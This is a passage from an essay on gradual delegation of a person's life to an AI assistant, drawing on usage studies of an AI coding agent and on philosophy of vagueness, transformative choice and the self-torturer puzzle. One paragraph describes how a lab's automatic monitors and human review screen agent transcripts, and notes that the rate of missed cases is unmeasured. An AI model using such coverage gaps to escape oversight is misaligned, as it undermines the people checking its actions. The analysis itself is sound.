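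New models often perform better on average than the ones they replace, so an old model's record can understate how reliable its successor is overall. But a model that makes fewer mistakes can still make them in new places, and a user who has learned where the old model goes wrong will be checking the wrong places. People also tend to give a better model more to do, so it soon faces tasks on which its predecessor had no record.

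Successive models from one company probably have a lot in common, so throwing away the old record every time would be wasteful. A sensible compromise is to retest. A clinic could keep a file of past cases with known answers, including every case the old system got wrong, and run the new model on them before using it with patients. The clinic could then return to full review for a while. Ana could save fifty awkward messages for the same purpose and go back to reading drafts for two weeks.

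Cost again limits how much retesting anyone will do. A company that had to repeat 250 reviewed refills in each of ten drug groups every ten weeks would need physicians for some 13,000 reviews a year, and might save little by using AI. Companies will be tempted to give the new model the old one's permissions without repeating the reviews.

### How users widen what they delegate

Outside medicine, people rarely run trials with fixed numbers of cases. They give an AI system more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on this. It analysed how people use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Claude Code normally asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all of them. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40%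 for users who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. New users, with around ten sessions behind them, interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops), and more experienced users in around 9%. Someone who approves every action beforehand has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Together with the evidence above, the higher rate therefore suggests that experienced users were still supervising Claude, but in a different way.

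It is less clear how reassuring this is. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more cautious reading of the same figures, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. Over 90% of their turns still ran without interruption. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had what she needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. And anyone who completes 750 sessions within months of signing up is unusually keen, and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

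When a user switches from approving each action to watching and interrupting, she also gets a worse record of the agent's performance. She used to see every action and could count the mistakes, but now she knows only about the problems she notices. She may prevent just as much damage, but she has less evidence for deciding whether to extend the agent's freedom again.

Better models alone don't seem to explain why users give AI more freedom. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, whereas it should have jumped with each model release if users had been responding only to what the new models could do. Anthropic takes this as a sign that, among other things, users were building up trust. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, and the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout. Greater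 freedom sometimes went along with better results. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

When businesses build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people are involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says this is partly because nobody can approve each of several thousand actions. But it means people check less on complex tasks, where a good record on easy tasks is least informative. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible, so most of the resulting mistakes can probably be corrected for now.

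Nearly half of these actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can often run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an AI's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. People may come to trust AI more slowly in those fields, or may trust it without having checked much.

In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more someone knew about the field, the more work Claude did per instruction. Even a very long record of this kind consists of tasks that a person chose, so it covers the kind of delegation in most of Ana's steps but not in her tenth.

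### A quarter of the research at one company

Institutions can expand what they delegate to AI faster than individuals do. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led about 26% of the company's own AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives details of the method.

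Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models. It sorted these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded each kind on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" is the level just below full autonomy, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. No task reached full autonomy, but over 90% of the work was at least collaborative.

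The number therefore depends on one company's models judging how much those same models do. It also counts only work that reached the threshold for "led". If much of the work was just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement across the board could have moved a large part of it above the threshold by August. The number also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how well the work turns out.

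Checking at this scale relies heavily on AI as well. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and the fifty or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. This is a reasonable way to find the worst behaviour that the monitors can recognise, but to measure how often they miss something, somebody would have to read a random sample of the transcripts that the system did not flag.

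Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and track these measures. But the public may find it hard to learn from such a record, as an early attempt at outside scrutiny shows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, drew on internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

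### Good work and a better life

METR set out to assess how much AI is speeding up research and development at Anthropic. This goes further than a test score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks measure what AI systems can do, but not how much they speed up a company's work. Still, an institution can work faster without being better off. One would also want to know whether the company makes better decisions than it would have with less delegation, and whether its staff still understand what they are in charge of.

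In the acne pilot, Nolla measures the system by its agreement with clinicians, which is evidence that it performs well. But the company justifies the pilot by saying that AI can get care to people who would otherwise go without, and agreement with clinicians doesn't measure that benefit. If every patient would have seen a dermatologist within the week, even perfect agreement would bring only a little convenience. A system somewhat worse than a doctor could still do a lot of good if most of the patients would have had no treatment at all. To measure the benefit, somebody would have to find out who the patients are, what they would have done without the app, and whether their skin got better.

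A record of performance helps to fill in the probabilities in the expected value formula. It can show Ana how likely the assistant is to pay a bill late. It doesn't show her how much she would value living with an assistant that pays her bills, and Paul's problem is about the values. After a year of step 6 she has some experience of that life, which is more useful to her than any error rate. But she can't easily say how the year would have gone otherwise. If she is calmer, the reason may be that the bills are paid or that she has a kinder boss.

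She can make the comparison less vague by writing down what she hopes to get from each step before she takes it. This would also record her present standards in case they change, and might prompt her to ask whether she could still do the task herself. Suppose she hands over the budget in January because she wants two free evenings a week. By June the assistant has paid every bill on time, but she spends those evenings answering work email, so she has not got what she wanted from the step.

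## Whether many small changes make one transformation

Ana could read every step's record correctly and still be surprised by where the chain takes her. If no single step changes her much, she might infer that the whole chain can't either, and that she will therefore never face a transformative choice. Her inference has the same form as the ancient sorites paradox.

### The argument from small steps

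One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. So two grains aren't a heap, three aren't, and by the same reasoning neither are a million. This is the sorites paradox, named after *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. People reason the same way in everyday life, as when a dieter thinks that one chocolate will make no difference to her weight.

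For delegation, the argument goes like this:

1. Delegating nothing to AI does not transform Ana.
2. If some number of small steps does not transform her, one more small step won't transform her either.
3. Therefore no number of small steps transforms her, whether she takes ten or a thousand.

If the argument worked, Ana could hand over her whole life and remain the same person, provided that she did it slowly enough.

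Her list of ten steps doesn't quite fit the argument. Neighbouring cases in a sorites must differ only slightly, and step 10, where the assistant starts to set her goals, is a big change from step 9, so premise 2 isn't plausible there. But she could divide the handover into a thousand steps, giving the assistant one kind of purchase, one contact or one minor goal at a time.

A sorites argument also needs a scale that determines whether a vague word applies, as the number of grains more or less determines whether something is a heap. The number of tasks Ana delegates doesn't determine whether she has changed, because she could delegate a thousand restaurant bookings and stay exactly as she was. The argument is therefore interesting only if each step slightly changes what she knows, whom she deals with or what she wants.

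### How premise 2 fails

Most philosophers who work on vagueness reject premise 2, but they disagree about how it fails. Some think there is a sharp boundary that nobody can find. Perhaps the 613th step transforms Ana, in which case premise 2 is false of that step alone. On this view, she could never identify the step because people's knowledge of such things has a margin for error. She can know that she is still untransformed only if slightly more delegation would leave her untransformed, and just before the boundary it wouldn't. Even supporters admit that this view sounds implausible, since it is hard to see what could give a word like "transformed" such an exact meaning.

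Others think people can draw the boundary in several acceptable places. The philosopher Diana Raffman imagines someone counting down from 60 and saying at each age whether a ballerina of that age is old. The person counting could stop saying yes at 33, at 32 or at 31 and a half without making a mistake. Similarly, one of Ana's friends might say Ana became a different person at step 500, and another might say step 640. Wherever a friend draws the line, one step crosses it, so premise 2 is false of that step. But there is no step where everybody must draw the line. Supervaluationists, who hold a related view, count a statement as true if it is true for every acceptable way of drawing the line. On their view, it is true that some step transforms Ana, but it isn't true of any particular step that it transforms her.

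Truth might also come in degrees. In fuzzy logic, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2016) explains, "There is a heap" becomes slightly less true with each grain that someone takes away, and no single grain makes it go from perfectly true to perfectly false. (Williamson himself defends the sharp boundary.) Suppose that "Ana is untransformed" starts with a truth value of 1, and that each of the thousand steps lowers it by 0.001. On a standard rule, an if-then statement falls short of perfect truth by the amount that truth drops between its two halves. Each instance of premise 2 then has a value of 0.999, which is so close to true that hardly anyone would dispute it. But the argument uses the premise once for every step, and the shortfalls add up. After n steps, the argument guarantees only that the conclusion has a value of at least

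1 − 0.001n

The guarantee is 0.9 after a hundred steps and nothing at all after a thousand.

Philosophers have not settled which account is right. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, objects to both sharp boundaries and supervaluationism, and thinks fuzzy logic may do better. But supporters of fuzzy logic have to justify the numbers they assign as degrees of truth, and a single scale may be too simple. If an assistant changes one user's friendships and another's ambitions, there may be no fact about which user it has changed more.

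Ana doesn't need to wait for philosophers to agree, because premise 2 is less than perfectly true on all of these accounts. Raffman hypothesizes that people find it so convincing because they confuse two claims. They rightly think that any distinction between two neighbouring cases would be arbitrary when they look at them together, but they confuse this with the claim that the word can never stop applying as they go along the series. If Ana compares each new arrangement only with the one before, she may never find a difference worth mentioning, even if the arrangement has changed a great deal since she started.

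The argument also works in reverse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose that the thousand steps transform Ana, and that removing one small step never makes the difference. Then 999 steps transform her too, and so do 998, and eventually a single appointment reminder does. Someone who warns Ana against calendar apps because nobody can say where to stop relies on the same faulty premise. So neither the small size of the steps nor the lack of a clear line shows whether the chain is harmful. Even if the chain transforms her, it might change her for the better.

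### Having to decide anyway

Ana has to accept or decline the next feature, even where a philosopher could just call the case borderline. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, calls this kind of problem a practical sorites. In one example, which he takes from Richard Tuck, a shepherd has a day to build a cairn, a pile of stones that will guide him in the hills. One stone never makes the difference between a few stones and a cairn, so he always has a reason to put off fetching the next one, and at nightfall he has no cairn.

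Elson then makes the example precise. A cairn now takes exactly fifteen stones, each stone takes half an hour to move, and nightfall is ten hours away. The shepherd can watch television for two and a half hours, and then he has to start. One particular half-hour makes the difference between getting his cairn and not getting it. In the vague version he can't tell how long he can wait, so he would be wise to start with time to spare.

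If Ana wants to avoid a transformation, she would be wise to stop while she is clearly still herself. She will have to guess where the unclear region begins, and any exact limit will be a little arbitrary, but that is no reason to do without one. In another of Elson's examples, someone wants to stay up as late as she can and still have a restful night. She can't show that one more minute would spoil it, but if she stays up another minute each time for that reason, she will be up all night.

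### Love and other slow changes

Love can transform two people over decades, even if no single event, such as a dinner together, transforms them. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that partners may grow apart through changes so small that neither notices anything until a serious rift appears.

People can also change like this without deliberate steps. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that ordinary experiences can transform someone "not singularly but cumulatively". One of their examples is a white person who lives in a non-white neighbourhood. He sees an official dismiss a resident's complaint, then finds that public services are patchy, then watches the police treat some teenagers roughly. At first these look like isolated mishaps, but over the years he comes to see them as evidence of racism. No single incident changed his outlook,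 and he never decided to change it. Most people would probably say he has learned something, so an unchosen transformation isn't necessarily bad.

Carel and Kidd, however, count even the slight changes in knowledge and preferences that everyone undergoes each day as transformative if they add up to a large enough change. By that standard, nearly everyone has transformative experiences, such as growing up and growing old. Ullmann-Margalit agrees that every choice changes us somewhat and that the changes accumulate with age, but reserves the word "opting" for a sharp break. Ana would have changed between thirty and forty even without an assistant, so finding a difference isn't enough. We need to know how much of the difference comes from delegation and whether it affects her core values.

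### Three ways for steps to add up

Unlike grains in a heap, small changes may add up unevenly. Ana's steps could also transform her because one matters far more than the rest, or because some have effects together that they don't have separately.

Ana's messages to her friends are probably a case of smooth accumulation. Before step 2, she often worked out what she thought about a friend's troubles while writing to that friend. Each message the assistant writes takes away a little of that thinking. No single message matters, but after five years she may know much less about her friends and care less about them.

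Step 9 may contain a hidden threshold, where a single step causes most of the change. Decisions about Ana's health or savings used to require her approval, but from this step on they take effect unless she says no. The app might present this as a change to one setting, and for weeks she might not notice any difference. But if she stops thinking about such decisions, she may eventually have no views of her own about how to trade a longer life against a more comfortable one.

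Steps 7 and 8 could together have an effect that neither would have alone. If the assistant negotiates her job but she still chooses her own news and company, she will hear from friends what other people earn and how they like their work, and can judge the offers it brings her. If it selects her news and contacts but she does her own negotiating, she will learn from employers what is available. With both steps in place, the assistant negotiates for her and also selects most of what she would use to judge the result. She could then come to want exactly the sort of career it finds for her.

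To tell these patterns apart, a company could ask its users the same questions about their priorities every few months and score how far their answers had moved, beyond the change it would expect anyway. Here are some invented scores for steps 7 and 8:

| Steps taken | Smooth accumulation | Threshold at step 8 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 7 only | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 8 only | 10 | 19 | 1 |
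| Both | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose Ana takes step 7 and then step 8. If the changes accumulate smoothly, her scores are 0, 10 and 20. If there is a threshold at step 8, or if the two steps interact, her scores are 0, 1 and 20. All three patterns end at 20, so her final score can't show which one occurred. Distinguishing a threshold from an interaction requires scores from people who took step 8 without step 7, which a company could collect by offering the two steps to different users in random order. Ana could try switching off step 7 and keeping step 8, but if her priorities stayed the same, this might only mean that the change had outlasted its cause.

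If Ana takes stock only once every three years, a smooth change will look to her like a jump, just as a couple who suddenly discover a rift may have been growing apart at a steady rate for ten years. If there is a threshold, she may put it in the wrong place, because the effects of step 9 may not show until after step 10, and she will then blame step 10. Her memory is unreliable too. Raffman suggests that when someone goes through a series case by case and finally changes her verdict, she tends to change it for the cases just before as well. Once Ana decides that she is a different person, she may feel that she already was one several steps ago, even though she would have denied it at the time.

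The right precaution depends on the pattern. If the changes accumulate smoothly, Ana needs to limit their total, and it matters less which tasks she keeps. If step 9 is a threshold, the eight careful steps before it give her little protection, and she should treat step 9 as a big decision. If steps 7 and 8 interact, she can safely take either one, but not both.

Whether Ana should turn back after going too far depends on what she wanted to protect. Elson distinguishes wanting something outright from wanting more of it rather than less. The shepherd wants a finished cairn, so once it is too late to finish one, he may as well watch television. If Ana wanted only to avoid becoming a different person, she might similarly conclude that holding back no longer had any point. But if she wants to keep as much of her own judgement as she can, taking back even one task is worth something at any stage.

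### Drifting

A drifter, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, knows that she is making decisions but never believes that any of them is big. A convert, such as someone overwhelmed by a religious experience, does know that her life is about to change, but feels that she has no alternative.

Ullmann-Margalit takes an example from the novel *Effi Briest*, whose heroine has a brief affair with an officer, with catastrophic consequences. Effi seems to have drifted into her affair, whereas Tolstoy's Anna Karenina seems to have opted for hers. Drug addicts are another example, since they may have decided each time to take the drug without ever deciding to become addicts.

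A person can drift while making each decision carefully. Ana could read the description of every new feature, try it for a month and keep notes, and still be drifting, because she lacks the belief that the steps together might change who she is. She might have stopped if someone had shown her the list of ten.

Ullmann-Margalit also speculates that some drifters deceive themselves to avoid facing big decisions. People may be poorly equipped for such decisions, which are demanding and so rare that people have little past experience to draw on. Taking small, reversible steps actually makes a decision smaller, whereas someone who deceives herself only treats a big decision as a small one.

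This is a serious accusation, and it needs evidence that Ana had signs in front of her and ignored them. Ullmann-Margalit accepts that an outsider can't always see what sort of decision someone is making. How much there is to see depends partly on how the steps add up. A friend could point out that step 9 reverses who has to speak up, but perhaps nobody would notice years of slightly less thoughtful messages, and anyone who considers steps 7 and 8 separately will miss what they do together. Warning signs are also easy to find once we know how a story ended, so the fair test is what a well-informed friend could have said at the time.

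Ana's own behaviour would be better evidence of whether she is deceiving herself. Suppose she avoids opening her bank statements because she suspects she would no longer understand them, or tells her sister not to let an assistant do what Ana's already does. She then seems to have some idea of where she is heading and to be hiding it from herself. If she has never thought about it, she is drifting without deceiving herself.

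### Who chose the result?

Ana might intend the endpoint from the start. Perhaps she wants to spend her life painting and hopes that an assistant will eventually take care of everything else, including deciding what else is worth her time. The small steps are then her way of choosing the transformation, even though she can't know what the result will be like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes many transformations in roughly this way. Someone who sets out to become a wine connoisseur doesn't yet fully understand what connoisseurs enjoy, but she understands enough to aim at it, and she learns to value it along the way.

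The comparison works less well for Ana's last step. Callard's wine student develops her own taste and can use it to judge her progress. If Ana succeeds in living by the assistant's goals, she will have handed that kind of judgment over to the assistant.

Alternatively, Ana might foresee the endpoint without intending it. She only wants free evenings, but she can see that at this rate the assistant will be running most of her life within three years, and she carries on. She has accepted that result, so she can hardly complain later that it happened without her knowledge.

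If Ana fails to foresee it, her case is more like one that Carel and Kidd call involuntary, in which someone runs into the road to save a child, is hit by a car and loses the ability to walk. The rescuer's own act led to the injury, though she didn't choose to be disabled. Carel and Kidd distinguish this from nonvoluntary transformation, in which a person's own choices play no such part, as when the writer Primo Levi's captors sent him to Auschwitz. Ana is closer to the rescuer, because she took each step herself. But the rescuer acted in an instant, while Ana had several years and ten occasions to ask where the steps were leading. How far she is responsible depends on whether she could have found out by asking.

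Somebody else may have foreseen the transformation. If the company planned all ten steps and put them in that order because few people would accept the last one first, then the company chose the transformation, although Ana didn't. But ten product teams could just as easily have each added a useful feature without ever meeting to discuss what the features would do together, in which case nobody chose the result.

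### Consent to the steps and consent to the whole

Suppose the company was honest about every step, Ana could refuse each one without penalty, and she said yes ten times. Has she consented to the life she ends up with?

There is a good case that she has consented to the endpoint. The tenth step leads directly to it, so if she understood that step when she took it, she knew what sort of life she was agreeing to. Nobody forced or tricked her, and the nine earlier steps had given her a better idea of that life than she could have had at the start. *Transformative Experiences* (Pereira 2025) gives an example in the spirit of Ullmann-Margalit's strategy. On this view, somebody who can't rationally and authentically choose to become an astronaut all at once can still choose to go to space camp, then to enter a spaceship simulator, and so on until she is an astronaut. It would be odd to say that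 she had never consented to being one.

But unlike the astronaut, who knew where space camp might lead, a drifter does not know where her choices might lead. Inferring that she chose the whole change because she chose each step can also be a sorites. If Ana chose the life she had after five steps and freely took a sixth, it seems that she chose the life she had after six. This inference may be very nearly right each time, and yet she may not have chosen the life she has after a thousand small steps.

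The case against consent is that nobody ever put the endpoint to her as a whole. Each time, the company asked whether she would like the next arrangement better than the current one. This is a step comparison, which judges a step only against the state just before it. She never had to make a whole-chain comparison, which would judge where she has got to against where she started. She could honestly prefer each arrangement to the last and never consider whether she would rather have her old life back. (The self-torturer's puzzle shows how badly this can go.)

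The company may describe each step honestly and still not tell Ana how the steps interact, which is what she most needs to know. Suppose a patient agrees to one drug in March and another in June, after a doctor accurately describes the side effects of each. If the two drugs are dangerous together and the doctor doesn't mention it, her consent in June was not properly informed. Ana is in the same position if steps 7 and 8 interact and the company describes only what each does alone. If the effects accumulate smoothly instead, Ana has less of an excuse, because she could have added them up herself.

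Ana might add that she would have refused the whole package if the company had offered it on the first day. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people would turn down a marriage proposal on a first date, and that doesn't show that they never consented to the marriage they have twenty years later. Its strength depends on why she would have refused. If she didn't trust the assistant because she had never seen it work, her objection may have been resolved as she used it. But if she didn't want anything else to set her goals, two years of bills paid on time and polite messages have not resolved her objection, and she may have stopped objecting without learning anything relevant to it.

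Marriage differs from Ana's chain because, although a couple get to know each other in small steps, at some point one of them usually raises the question of the whole relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that wedding vows typically include a pledge for life, even though neither partner can know how the other will change. The vow can't cover everything that follows, but it makes both of them consider the relationship as a whole.

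Similarly, before step 7, Ana's assistant could show her all ten steps and a description of an ordinary week that she wrote before step 1, then ask which life she wants. If she chooses to continue, her answer is much closer to consent to the whole change than ten separate agreements would be, provided she still judges by something like the values she had when she wrote the description.

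## How steps that each look worthwhile can end in a worse place

Ana might prefer each new arrangement to the one before it, yet not prefer the last to the first. Comparing one step at a time can therefore lead her astray even if she is careful. The American philosopher Warren Quinn described such a case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990).

### The self-torturer

A man agrees to wear a portable medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference between them. At the start of each week he may try out and compare different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then either stays at his present setting or advances by one. Each advance earns him $10,000, and he can never go back to a lower setting.

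The offer looks good every week, because he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart. In Quinn's description, he will eventually be in so much pain that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. At setting 1,000, that fortune would be $10 million. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that the pain needn't be especially intense at any one moment to be this bad, since he will have it constantly for the rest of his life.

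The man's preferences go round in a circle. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call such preferences cyclic. They cause trouble for expected utility theory because no set of values fits them:

v(1000) > v(999) > … > v(1) > v(0) > v(1000)

Many decision theorists conclude that the man is irrational and that someone could exploit him. If he could move the dial both ways, a dealer could charge him a small fee for each move up and a large one for the return from 1,000 to 0, then start again. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore agrees with Quinn that this verdict is unhelpful. The man may be unable to change his preferences, and he still has to decide what to do this week. His preferences are not unusual either. A smoker may always prefer quitting after one more cigarette to quitting now, yet prefer quitting now to never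 quitting.

The puzzle arises even if the self-torturer can feel each increase in pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman note in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that most people would accept slightly more pain for a large sum of money but would refuse a lifetime of agony at any price. They also imagine an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier weeks, blames his pain on an accident and has no reason to expect another offer. He may end up at the same terrible setting, but each of his choices seems sensible given what he knew. The original self-torturer's conduct looks foolish because he knows that each offer is part of a series.

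A drifter is a little like the amnesiac, since she doesn't see her choices as a series either.

### Planning where to stop

Quinn's answer was that the self-torturer should plan where to stop by comparing settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50, 100 and 150, rather than neighbouring ones. At some point in this series the extra money will clearly stop being worth the extra pain, and he should plan to stop before that.

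He may find it hard to keep to the plan. Suppose he has decided to stop at 300. Once there, he can take one more step and get another $10,000 without feeling any more pain. According to White, Quinn held that a reasonable plan still binds someone who correctly foresaw all the facts, including what he would later prefer. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that the man can expect to regret abandoning the plan, since it is his best protection against sliding much further. But Tenenbaum and Raffman describe someone who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind when she arrives, and stops at 26. She has another $10,000 and feels no different, so it is hard to say what she did wrong.

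White has another objection. Suppose the self-torturer never makes a plan and just assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, but ends up at 1,000. He hasn't broken a plan, because he never had one. White argues that the self-torturer's mistake can't simply be his failure to make a plan either, because someone equally careless might happen to stop at a reasonable setting and so avoid the main error.

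White therefore proposes that the self-torturer should choose as if he had planned from the start. He may advance only if a reasonable plan made at setting 0 could have included that advance. White thinks people go wrong by judging each setting against "the shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor", when they should compare it with all the settings at which they could have stopped. To choose the stopping point, he borrows Erik Carlson's rule of stopping at the highest setting that one prefers to every lower setting. If some comparisons are too close to judge, one applies the rule to Quinn's coarser series.

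Portmore doubts that a plan nobody made can have this authority. If a man at setting 900 doesn't care what he might have planned years ago, it is unclear why that plan should affect what he does now. On Portmore's own view, the self-torturer may begin with only a vague intention to stop early, but he must commit to a particular stopping point before he reaches a setting where continuing would risk taking him past all the acceptable ones. White's careless man went wrong by continuing when he should already have committed to a stopping point.

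Portmore thinks that someone who has made a reasonable resolution shouldn't reconsider it because of the temptation it was meant to defeat, unless something relevant has changed. In his example, Quintin has resolved to stop at 50. Portmore grants that Quintin would prefer to be at 51, and even says that Quintin should take a pill that would make his hand slip. But Quintin can't go to 51 deliberately without giving in to the wish for another $10,000, and he made the resolution because he knew he would have that wish.

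Portmore accepts this principle mainly because it is intuitive, so it may not persuade the woman who stopped safely at 26. She can say that her second decision was as firm as her first and made her richer. But she could have said the same at 27. Her case supports her only because she did stop, and someone still at 25 doesn't yet know that she will.

### A bad series without a bad step

Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is a mistake to look for the week in which the self-torturer went wrong. They compare him to someone writing a book. She doesn't have to write on any particular afternoon, and on many afternoons she would rather read another newspaper article, which wouldn't stop her finishing the book. But if she always does what she would rather do, she will never finish it. They call writing the book a vague project. It takes many actions, none of them necessary on its own, and no exact point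 marks its completion. Someone can fail at such a project without acting irrationally at any particular moment, because the irrationality is in the whole pattern of actions.

On this view, the self-torturer has a vague project of living without much pain. The project requires him to stop somewhere before the end and permits him to refuse the money along the way, though no single refusal is necessary.

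This explains why the same offer can be harmless by itself. In one of their examples, Barry already has chronic back pain as bad as the self-torturer's would be at his stopping point. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't feel. It seems reasonable for Barry to accept, and Tenenbaum and Raffman think a good solution must allow this while still requiring the self-torturer to stop.

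White replies that permission to act on a vague project must have limits. If a philosopher is working on an article in her office when the nuclear power plant down the road begins to leak, she should leave. The article needs work like this, but she could do it just as well at home. One might explain this with the principle that she should take an option that clearly helps with something important when it makes no appreciable difference to her other projects. But the self-torturer could use the same principle to justify taking the money every week. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't say enough about when someone may turn down an apparent improvement, and Portmore complains that their view leaves open whether the self-torturer should advance this week.

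Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, argues that philosophers mislead when they describe the puzzle, as they usually do, as a series of rational choices that predictably takes the man to an option that serves his preferences worse than the one he started with. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, explains how her later book *Choosing Well* helps to show what is wrong with this description. Because the man's preferences are cyclic, he will prefer another setting wherever he stops. At setting 300 he would rather be at 301, and at 1,000 he would rather be at 0. So he can't be at fault just for ending up with an option he ranks below another.

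Andreou's solution is that people compare options in pairs but also sort them into categories, such as terrible or fantastic, and that it is irrational to end up in a lower category than necessary. The self-torturer can rationally stop at any of the fantastic settings, even though he would prefer the next one. This suits Ana's situation, because she may be unable to say whether her life is better after four steps or after three, yet be sure that both are better than a life she would hate.

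### Whether one of the steps is already a mistake

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), thinks the puzzle rests on an arithmetic error. If a hundred equal increases in pain are not worth a hundred payments, then on average one increase is not worth one payment. The early increases may have been worth it, because $10,000 means more to someone who has little money. In that case the later ones were even worse value, and at least the hundredth was a mistake considered by itself.

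Chappell also denies that people should care about vague projects such as living a relatively pain-free life. Suppose that a life with 19 units of pain clearly counts as relatively pain-free and one with 25 clearly doesn't. It would be strange to mind going from 19 to 25 more than going from 0 to 19, a larger increase, just because the phrase no longer applies at 25. Pain is a matter of degree, and each extra unit is bad whatever we call the total.

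In *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016), Chappell replaces the money with a short burst of pleasure that is equally good every time. If a thousand bursts are not worth the lifelong pain that comes with them, and each turn of the dial adds the same amount of both, then not even one turn is worth it.

Chappell had argued in an earlier post, also called *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), that two settings may feel different even if the self-torturer can't tell them apart. That would answer the objection that he can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. If 0 felt exactly like 1, and 1 exactly like 2, and so on, then 0 would feel exactly like 1,000, which it doesn't. He might also detect a small difference indirectly. If 3 is noticeably more painful than 1 but not noticeably more painful than 2, then 2 must be more painful than 1.

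Tenenbaum and Raffman describe another way to detect small differences that Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest. The self-torturer tries each setting many times and says how it feels. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time, which would be evidence that the next one hurts more.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, and that some cases don't involve a gradual worsening. For example, each cigarette might carry the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, so that each one presents the same trade-off. They think standard theory then implies that a smoker with stable preferences should either never smoke or always smoke, although smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting seems perfectly sensible. Chappell's bursts of pleasure have a similar structure, and Chappell accepts the strict conclusion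 in that case.

Elson agrees with Chappell that some advance is already a mistake, and adds that it may be vague which one. In his model, the net value of money and pain rises to a peak and then falls, and the self-torturer should stop somewhere in the unclear region around the peak. Budolfson compares this with the economics of pollution, where a little may be worth having for what it makes possible, but beyond some level another unit does society more harm than good. Elson admits that his account does not solve one difficulty. If an increase in current makes no difference to how the self-torturer feels, it is hard to see why he should ever refuse $10,000 for it, since pain is bad only because of how it feels.

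That difficulty matters less for delegation. If Ana forgets how to manage her money or loses touch with a friend, she has lost something whether or not she feels the loss. Chappell's view therefore fits her case better than it fits Quinn's, and at least one of her steps may be a mistake on its own. Tenenbaum and Raffman are still right that she could examine every step and find nothing wrong, as a numerical example shows.

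### Ten steps with fixed values

Suppose that Ana's values stay the same throughout, so that none of the trouble comes from changes in what she wants. Each of her ten steps brings 10 units of benefit, mostly in saved time. The costs come from what she no longer practises, hears about or keeps an eye on, and k steps cost 1.5k² in total. The net value of taking k steps is then

10k − 1.5k²

The harm grows faster than the benefits because delegated tasks affect each other. For example, Ana could check the assistant's budget against her own shopping, but not if the assistant also does the shopping. We get the formula if each delegated task does 1.5 units of harm by itself and each pair of tasks does another 3. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, so the total harm is 15 + 135 = 150.

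| Steps taken | Total benefit | Total cost | Net value | Cost added by the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
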